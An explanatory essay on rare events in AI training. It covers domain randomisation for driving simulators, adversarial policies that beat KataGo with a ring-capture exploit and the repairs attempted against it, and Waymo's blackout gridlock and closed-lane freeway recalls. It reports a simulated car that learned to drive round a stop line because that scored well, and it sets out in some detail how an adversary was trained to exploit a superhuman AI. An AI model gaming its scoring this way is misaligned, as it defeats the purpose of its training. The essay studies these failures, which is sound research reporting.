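Machine-learning researchers use much the same method, which they call domain randomisation. They randomly vary a simulator's conditions during training so that the learner does not depend on any one version of them. Gigaflow's distorted maps, faulty traffic lights and erratic drivers are examples.

Like the pilots with predictable practice, a program trained without variety can become very good at its exercise and still do badly against a new opponent. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two versions of a program that plays simulated air hockey, one trained only against a single fixed opponent and the other trained by self-play. The first version beat its training opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost to the self-play version by 14.3 to 0.7.

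Variety helps both pilots and machines, but people need far fewer examples. Gigaflow's network needed about 9,500 years of simulated driving, while the pilots needed half an hour. Even counting all their earlier flying, the pilots averaged roughly one year in the air. The comparison is loose because the network had to learn driving from scratch, while the pilots already knew how to fly.

The researchers also told the pilots that they could use the throttles to make up for a failed rudder. Gigaflow's network received only points, so it had to find every such relationship by trial and error. A one-sentence explanation like the one the pilots received can replace a lot of practice for someone who already understands the terms.

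### From the simulator to the real world

The simulation-to-reality gap refers to the differences between a simulator and the world, which can make skills learned in the simulator fail outside it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found a similar gap between two simulators. They adapted Gigaflow's approach to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the resulting program in a real car. When they moved their two networks to the CARLA benchmark, these scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on the three sets of routes, compared with between 92 and 99 for Gigaflow's network.

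Some of this shortfall comes from smaller networks and less training. Sisask and colleagues used networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained them on 57 and 630 years of driving rather than 9,500. But they traced some of the failures to differences between the simulators. In their own simulator, a car committed a violation if it crossed the stop line on red. CARLA also counted a violation if the car had crossed the line legally but was not fully inside the junction when the light changed. This difference accounted for about 84 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they examined.

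The other violations happened because the simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, and the car learned to drive round it in the oncoming lane. More practice would not remove this behaviour, because it scored well in training, so the researchers would have to change the scoring.

Domain randomisation helped the networks cope with differences in steering. During training, the simulator multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The pilots in Landman's experiment adapted to a similar change more easily. After a short familiarisation flight, they were used to the handling of a light aircraft in a cockpit modelled on a jet's.

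The behaviour of other drivers is harder to simulate than steering. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road met one on the main road. None ended in a collision, but in 59 per cent of them the car on the main road gave way. That works when both cars run the same program, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem and proposes adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training. The paper reports that the resulting program coordinates well with recordings of human drivers that were not used in training. This remedy requires little human data, but recorded drivers cannot respond to the program, so the result does not establish whether the remedy works with people who can.

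Pilots face a simulation-to-reality gap too. The pilot flying Air France 447 had practised with unreliable airspeed readings four months before the crash, but at low altitude and with the controls in their normal mode. Landman and colleagues trained and tested their pilots in the same simulator, so their results do not show how well varied practice carries over to a real aircraft, where the pilot's life is at stake.

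### When volume of practice wins

Large amounts of practice work best when a simulator represents the important parts of a task accurately and a score can measure how well the task is done. Merging in dense traffic meets both conditions, because the movements of cars at low speed are easy to calculate and a collision is easy to detect. The possible arrangements of cars are too numerous to explain one by one, and a human driver will never have 90 million km in which to learn to merge.

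A few well-chosen runs are more useful when a principle covers many cases and the learner can grasp it, as the pilots did with uneven thrust. They also cost less when each run needs an instructor or a real vehicle.

More simulated practice helps least with events that never come up in the simulation, and an accurate simulator does not guarantee that they will come up. A computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, yet KataGo, a program that became superhuman by playing against itself, still has a weakness that amateurs can exploit.

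## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple plan

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against the program KataGo 2–1. He played with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought even one win would be a good result for him. A few years earlier, an amateur named Kellin Pelrine gave a leading KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won, using a plan that a human opponent could easily have stopped.

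### The ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

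The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join up in a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. If the inner group survives long enough, the ring runs out of liberties first and the attacker captures all of it. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but plays elsewhere, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by the researchers who found the weakness. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture.

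### How researchers found it

KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search tries sequences of moves and applies the network to the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Like Gigaflow's driving network, KataGo learned by self-play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played many games against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. Because the adversary began with random parameters, the researchers matched it first with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

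The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers blocked this with a rule against harmful passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played. They repeated the training against the protected version, and the adversary learned to capture rings of stones. This training used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

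| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 per cent |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3 per cent |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82 per cent |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72 per cent |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. It takes more than an hour per move at 10 million visits on an expensive home computer.

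The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same team, shows that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the adversary twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points.

Pelrine, another member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server, which ran a version of KataGo. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

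Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. These rates are low, but a player that loses to novices should win no games against such opponents, and the adversary was choosing its moves as if it were still playing KataGo. Pelrine, who could adapt, beat Leela Zero in six games out of nine at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the ring by hand against several more programs.

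### Why a ring is hard to count

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so its layers mostly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that it learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone.

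This works for a group that doesn't form a ring. Suppose a stone in the middle of a row has no liberties itself, but there are three to its left and two to its right. Adding the totals from the two sides gives five, which is correct. If the row bends into a ring with the same five liberties, the total from each side comes all the way round and includes all five. The sum is then ten, and it keeps growing if the totals go round again. As a result, the network treats the ring as safe when it is about to run out of liberties.

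To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the simpler method is nearly always good enough. When he edited misjudged positions so that the ring was broken but the inner group was still surrounded, the error disappeared. He was more than 70 per cent confident that his account was broadly right.

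### Why self-play left the gap

Training corrects a mistake only if the mistake hurts the player's results. When a ring forms in self-play, both players are copies of the same network, so both overrate it. The copy that owns the inner group treats its stones as dead and plays elsewhere, even though it could capture the ring. The ring survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the wrong count. A million games might contain 1,000 rings or fewer, and in most of those cases neither player would make the moves that expose the error.

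In theory, idealised self-play reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program sees only a tiny fraction of possible positions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Trudeau and Bowling's finding that programs are trained less well on positions deep in a game if every practice game starts from the opening.

### Attempts at repair

Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with a ring already under attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

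Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant points on the board. The researchers trained a new adversary against each repaired program. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports the result for the December 2023 network.

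| Repaired program, searching 65,536 visits per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 27 per cent |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 56 per cent |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 42 per cent |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78 per cent |

The researchers used a different adversary each time, so KataGo did not necessarily become weaker between December and May. The repairs made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and a new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. But each program still lost to some form of ring, and the differences between forms that gave the programs so much trouble are slight to a human player.

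The researchers also found a new weakness in the December 2023 network. An adversary got it to give away two stones when the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from capturing one back. The adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

The transformer's defeat counts against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success by combining convolution with a transformer. On 24 games from the original attack, their network reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. However, they trained the network on human games rather than self-play, and tested it only against an existing adversary. Tseng and colleagues had found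 existing adversaries easier to stop than new ones.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. A ring can have any number of liberties, share some of them with its neighbours, contain eyes of different sizes and touch three or four other groups, so there are far too many combinations to put into the training data.

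### An opponent who looks for the weakness

A sceptic could object that none of this is about rare events, because KataGo's opponent used a great deal of computing to find these positions and then steered every game towards them. Rare situations in traffic and weather are not chosen to make a system fail.

The objection is largely right about frequency. If a dangerous ring came up in one ordinary game in 1,000 and KataGo lost every such game, it would lose one ordinary game in 1,000 to the flaw. The adversary won 973 games in 1,000 by exploiting the same flaw. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measures a similar difference in small card games by taking legal moves away from programs trained by self-play, either at random or where an adversary chose. The adversary's choices did 2.2 times as much harm as random removals in a version of poker with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as much in one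 with 5,531. An adversary's win rate therefore does not measure how likely a program is to fail in normal use.

KataGo also makes unprovoked mistakes. One example is a line of play mentioned on KataGo Books, a site with KataGo's analyses of small boards. The program misjudges this line in live analysis, but it corrected the error when it explored the position further. Its errors about rings are more troubling because even 10 million visits were usually not enough to correct them.

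The attack is better evidence of how a flaw can stay hidden. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before them. The flaw went unnoticed through years of excellent results because the situation hardly ever came up. A flaw in a driving program could stay hidden in the same way, and enough miles would expose it even without an attacker. Developers who want to find such a flaw first may have to search for it as Wang and colleagues did, though a search can also turn up situations that would never occur on a road.

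### Gradual averages and sudden errors

Critics who say that machines fail abruptly can point to KataGo's collapse from 99 per cent confidence. Performance averaged over many cases usually declines more predictably. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared how well a large number of image-recognition models did on familiar test images and on images from different sources, such as wildlife cameras in new places. The models generally did worse on the unfamiliar images. When their accuracy on one set was plotted against their accuracy on the other, using a suitable scale, the results lay close to a straight line, so a model's score on familiar images was a good guide to its score on unfamiliar ones.

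The pattern was much weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from a different hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues later found real datasets where it reversed, and models that scored better on familiar images did worse on unfamiliar ones. A straight line across models also does not show how one model's performance changes as conditions get steadily worse, which researchers can test by distorting the same images more and more.

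In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared how well people and three well-known networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. They used twelve kinds of distortion, such as lower contrast or added noise. Both people and networks made more errors as the distortions grew stronger, but people's accuracy fell less for nearly every kind.

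After training on one kind of noise, networks beat people on that kind but did very badly on others. Practice with scattered black and white dots, for example, did not prepare a network for an even grey grain, although the two look much alike to a person. A small change in the type of noise undid most of what the networks had gained from training.

By 2021, people had mostly lost their lead over machines in recognizing unusual images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues tested newer models, some trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. The best ones beat people on most of the 17 sets of unusual images. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so a driver who can keep looking at a strange object should do better than they did.

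The models still tended to get different pictures wrong than people did. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos narrowed this difference by classifying pictures with models built to generate images. These models' accuracy on distorted images was close to that of people, and they made more human-like errors than earlier models did.

A model's average accuracy can decline steadily even when every individual error is sudden. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 vehicles in clear weather, 880 in light fog and 860 in thicker fog. At each step, it gets at least 20 vehicles wrong that it recognised before, and it may mistake one of them for an empty road. KataGo's results are similar. The adversary's share of wins falls fairly smoothly as KataGo searches more, from 97 to 82 to 72 per cent, but within a lost game KataGo's estimate of its chances can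 go from near-certain victory to near-certain defeat in a move or two.

A system is safer if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. If a car's software becomes less certain in fog, the car can slow down or call for help. But when a system is wrong and 99 per cent confident, its fallback rules have no warning to act on, however accurate it is on average.

### Experts who miss the obvious

People make confident errors of this kind too, as the pilots of Air France 447 did when they never recognised the stall. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, gave expert chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous one and a shorter, less familiar one. The players found the famous one and said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares in the solution they already had. When the researchers changed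 the position so that the famous solution no longer worked, the experts found the shorter one.

Experience does not prevent this and may help cause it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a typical growth, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, though most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

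Ring positions can fool people as well. Wu says that Go players are sometimes confused at first by a related shape, the two-headed dragon, in which two eyes that look false keep a group alive. But they usually grasp the idea soon after someone explains it. Shin also recovered quickly from a surprise in his match. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin said KataGo's unconventional second move in the first game made a month of preparation useless, although he thought the move was a slight mistake. He lost that game and won the next two within days. KataGo's developers have been adding ring positions to its training since 2022.

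## Robotaxis in a blackout and in closed freeway lanes

Every copy of KataGo has the same trouble with rings, so a plan that beats one copy will beat the rest. Waymo's driverless taxis also run largely the same software and rely on the same pool of remote assistance staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested human help at once that some blocked streets while they waited. On freeways in Arizona and California in 2026, Waymo's cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed, and did so again months after Waymo had sent a software fix to the whole fleet.

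### The power cut in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark along main roads. Police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

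Waymo's engineers had prepared for dark traffic signals by designing the cars to treat them as four-way stops, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases, a car would also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that its choice was safe. On that Saturday these requests spiked, the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer worsened the existing congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

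The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. A short wait for one car does little harm. The problem arose because so many cars needed an answer within the same few hours, and testing a single car at a dark signal would not have revealed it.

Most of the crossings seem to have gone well, but the 7,000 successes are hard to judge because Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the power cut, which is plausible, since human drivers were caught in it too. But some robotaxis did things that a human driver would probably have avoided. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that they appeared to stop in junctions and in moving lanes of traffic, and that some blocked other robotaxis.

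Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, considered several explanations before Waymo published its own. The power cut might have taken down the mobile network, or the cars might have rejected all the staff's suggestions. He had also seen companies in this industry manage requests badly when staff received more than they could answer. Waymo's account of a backlog supports this last explanation, although the company may simply have had too few people on duty.

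The order in which staff help robotaxis can matter as much as the number of staff. If one robotaxi is stuck behind another, helping the rear car first achieves nothing. Smith points out that a company that treats each car as independent will find this hard to handle.

Smith also argues that how a car behaves while it waits should affect how regulators classify it. SAE, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of driving automation. A level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself when it cannot continue, whereas a level 3 car depends on a person who is ready to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a robotaxi that pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not.

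### A thousand drivers and one program

A common-cause failure can come from a shared dependency as well as a shared flaw. In the blackout, all the cars depended on the same staff. Airliners can also have common-cause failures. They carry several airspeed probes so that they can fly safely if one fails, but ice probably blocked more than one of Air France 447's probes at the same time.

This matters even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 1,000 drivers face an unusual event, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck. On average, ten will get stuck. The number will be between 4 and 17 about 97 per cent of the time, and almost never zero.

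Now suppose that 1,000 cars run identical software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the event triggers a flaw they all share. The average number of stuck cars is still ten, but 99 times in 100 no car gets stuck, and in the remaining case all 1,000 do.

The difference matters if each additional stuck car does more harm than the last. This is probably true in city traffic, where stuck cars delay one another and everyone behind them. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that total harm grows with the square of the number of stuck cars.

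| Illustrative fleet of 1,000 | Average number stuck | Usual result | Worst likely result | Average disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent drivers, 1 per cent chance each | 10 | About 10 | About 17 | 110 |
| Identical software, flaw stops a fifth of the cars in 1 event in 20 | 10 | None | 200 | 2,000 |
| Identical software, flaw stops every car in 1 event in 100 | 10 | None | 1,000 | 10,000 |

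On this assumption, the fully shared flaw does about 90 times as much damage as independent failures. It is also harder to find beforehand, because most events produce no failures and the fleet's record looks perfect.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. Cars with the same software approach a hazard from different lanes, at different speeds and in different traffic, and most of the fleet is elsewhere. When Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, they did so in groups of three, five or seven. A power cut is more dangerous because it affects a large part of a city at once.

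Human drivers can also fail together. Fog or ice can catch many of them at once, and people with similar training can make the same mistake, as the Boeing 747 pilots did with false airspeed readings. But at a dark signal, each driver can decide when to go without waiting for an answer from a shared office.

### How a backlog grows

The staff can keep up until requests arrive faster than they can answer them, and after that the backlog grows quickly. Waymo's post leaves out how many assistants were on duty and how many requests they received, so the numbers here are illustrative too. Suppose there are 70 assistants and each request takes three minutes. One assistant answers 20 requests an hour, and all of them together answer 1,400. If 3,000 requests come in every hour, the backlog grows by:

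3,000 − (70 × 60 / 3) = 1,600 requests an hour

After one hour, a new request has to wait about 69 minutes, and after two hours the wait is more than two and a quarter hours. If requests drop to 400 an hour when the power returns, the staff still need more than three hours to clear the 3,200 waiting.

This arithmetic overstates the queue, because a car that is already waiting doesn't usually send further requests. Suppose the 3,000 requests come from 1,000 cars that each send three an hour while moving. As more cars stop, fewer requests come in, and the queue levels off at about 530 waiting cars. The other 470 send about 1,400 requests an hour, which is the most the staff can answer. The wait is then about 23 minutes instead of hours, but more than half the fleet is standing still at any moment.

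It could also be worse than this, because stopped cars block others, which may then need help too, and a request can take longer than three minutes to answer when the car has nowhere to go. Smith warns that handling requests poorly can cause delays that keep growing beyond those caused by the staff shortage alone.

To keep up with 3,000 requests an hour, the company in this example would need 150 assistants instead of 70, or an average answer time of 84 seconds. It could also reduce the number of requests by more than half. Waymo chose to reduce requests by sending its fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with less delay.

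An update of this kind costs far less than keeping 80 extra people on duty for a blackout that may not come for years, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake, and Waymo's post has no figure for this. If the staff nearly always confirmed what the car had already planned, the checks caused delays and did very little to improve safety.

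Smith calls the conditions that Saturday unusual "but still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had already urged companies and local officials to plan for overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and robotaxis blocking roads. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation had recommended emergency plans.

Another large jam followed on 4 July 2026, as crowds left San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026), traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, some for so long that their batteries ran out. Waymo's roadside crews cleared some, and tow trucks removed others. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the robotaxis blocked junctions and that at least two drove over exploding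 fireworks. Nobody reported an injury. The crowd, at least, was predictable, because the fireworks take place on the same date each year.

### Cars between the cones

Remote assistance works best when a car can stop and wait. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, explained in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that delay is a much bigger problem at 70 mph. At that speed a car covers about 31 metres every second, so it would travel more than five kilometres if an assistant took three minutes to answer. On a freeway, the software therefore has to handle the first part of a rare situation alone.

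Waymo's cars began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Their first trouble with roadworks came in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, when cars in six events drove past signs that closed a ramp and into construction zones that the authorities had planned. Waymo described the events in a recall filing to NHTSA, the federal regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). It restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

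On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction by driving between the cones. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month. He recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, and told CBS News that the car sped up and he thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car until it left the freeway.

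Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall was a software update for all 3,871 vehicles that had the fifth generation of its driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo said the fault may have occurred because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The update was meant to correct both. It helped the cars recognize construction zones better and ranked those zones higher against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and enabled remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began sending out the software on 16 June, and all affected cars had it by 29 June.

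Waymo reported that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. Over the following months, the company expanded its service area in California and added freeway trips in Austin.

### The incidents of November

The same fault, or a very similar one, recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that describes at least eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

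The next day, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove on to the hard shoulder before the police blocked that too (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

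On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman, quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. The DMV added that the November incidents happened after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work in the summer.

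The order has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It said the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

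On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy, and at the end of the month its only measure was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November.

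### What the cars were missing

Robotaxis might drive into a closed lane because the software doesn't detect the cones, detects them but gives something else priority, or has no knowledge of what they are for. Each of these faults needs a different repair.

There is some evidence of poor recognition. Waymo said its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs that closed the ramp. Hawkins also mentions that the cars rely partly on detailed stored maps. These maps will not show that a crew closed a lane an hour ago unless someone updates them. Informing the fleet of planned closures would help, but it would not have helped on Interstate 280, where the police were clearing debris or otherwise managing traffic at short notice, without cones or closure signs.

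Ranking probably mattered in May, since Waymo named it first in the recall. Such a fault can survive a repair. Suppose the software gives each possible path a penalty and takes the path with the lowest total. The penalty is 6 for staying behind an unsteady lorry and 4 for crossing a line of cones, so the car crosses the cones. Engineers raise the penalty for cones to 8, and the car now stays behind the lorry. But the penalty for staying behind a stopped vehicle is 9, so a car that meets one in its lane still crosses the cones.

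Making the penalty for crossing cones infinite would not solve the problem. A car would then hit a stopped vehicle rather than swerve into an empty coned-off lane, and it would not obey an officer who waved it through. The right penalty depends on what is behind the cones. A driver who knows that road crews put out cones to protect workers can see that it is acceptable to swerve into a closed lane to avoid a crash if the lane is empty, but not if it is full of people. The same driver would slow down after entering a closed lane by mistake, whereas the cars in the May recall could continue "at speed".

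The traffic break is the best evidence that Waymo's cars needed more than better cone detection. Police cars were holding back several lanes of traffic, and the Waymo treated them as an obstacle to pass. Someone who had never seen a traffic break could still work out that the police wanted everyone to stay behind them. Hawkins thinks a human driver would have coped with most of these situations.

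Other faults in the same fleet also occurred after the cars had detected the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads could detect that a lane might be too flooded to cross, yet slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing.

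The recall over hand signals follows the same pattern. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled to a Waymo at a junction, and it correctly stopped at the line. Something then briefly hid the officer from view, the car moved again, and there was a collision. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* notes that a motorist would keep obeying the officer even if a large lorry briefly came between them. People know that the officer is still there and that the order still applies.

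It is reasonable to explain these cases by saying that the cars do not understand the world, but the cases do not prove it. A flood threshold set too high or a timer set too short would cause some of the same behaviour, and an engineer could fix either without teaching the car anything about water or police work. The explanation is also too easy to apply after the fact, because almost any driving mistake looks like a failure to understand something.

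Waymo could use its own recordings to narrow down why a car entered a closed lane. If the software recorded the cones in the right places and the car still drove between them, detection was not the problem. Engineers could then test the repaired software in a simulation of the same closure, marked with barrels, flares or a parked police car instead of cones. If the software stays out of the lane only when it sees cones, it has learned to respond to the marker and not to the reason for staying out. It would be acting on something closer to that reason if it stayed out however the closure was marked, but used the empty lane when that was the only way to avoid a crash. Some developers hope to achieve this with driving models that reason in words.

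### Whether an emergency scene is an edge case

Companies often call events like these edge cases, and Entrepreneur reports that Waymo does. In a letter of 8 July 2026 to the developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) rejected the description: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the agency had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

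Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", meaning that a car without this ability lacks something it needs for ordinary service. He told developers to put their resources into the problem at once and said that NHTSA would meet them before the end of the month. The letter is addressed to the whole industry and names no company. It gives no counts or rates, so it cannot show whether driverless cars obstruct emergency workers more often than people do.

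In November, Waymo filed the recalls over closed lanes and hand signals. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, the company called the recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving, and said that its data confirmed it was making roads safer. By the time of the blackout, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars.

The crash record supports keeping the cars on city streets, but it does not address the regulator's complaint, because the company and the regulator are measuring different things. A car that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without touching anything, and a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count.

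A situation that is rare for one driver may be routine for a robotaxi company. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. Suppose, for illustration, that a passenger car encounters a particular kind of emergency scene once in 100,000 trips. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would encounter it about once a century, but Waymo's fleet would encounter it about five times a week. If the software responded unsuitably, the fleet would repeat that response until someone changed it.

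Calling closed lanes an edge case also became harder to justify as the cars kept encountering them. A developer might fairly have used the term, in Koopman's sense, for the first one in April. By November the company had recordings of at least 13 cars or events from the spring and could simulate as many variations as it wanted.

### One repair for every car

The main advantage of a shared program is that a company can fix every car quickly. Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks in June. No authority could retrain 3,871 motorists in that time or confirm that each had learned the lesson. Waymo can also remove its whole fleet from a situation it handles badly, as it did with freeways in May and again in November, whereas no authority has a comparable way to keep every human driver who misreads traffic cones off the freeway.

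This advantage depends on finding the right repair. Waymo's June update reached every car, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again. Repairs to KataGo likewise failed against new forms of the ring. The November filing refers to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane, so the earlier repair may have worked for the circumstances engineers had already seen.

The incident counts don't show whether the June repair helped, because Waymo's filings give no freeway mileage. The first filing lists 13 incidents for April and May, and the later one lists 11 between 1 October and 9 November, when the fleet was larger and served more freeways. The rate per mile fell by about 15 per cent if the cars drove the same number of freeway miles in both periods, and by more than 70 per cent if they drove three times as many in the second.

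A lower rate might still not be enough, because the people in a construction zone are on foot and the cars are travelling at freeway speed. None of the 24 incidents caused an injury, but so few incidents can't show that the next one won't. The company had already said it had corrected the problem, so it was reasonable for the DMV to act when the problem recurred, without waiting for a collision.

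The school-bus fault may be a second failed repair, since The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed its fix. That update also reached the whole fleet. A faulty update would spread just as quickly, so fast distribution makes testing before release more important.

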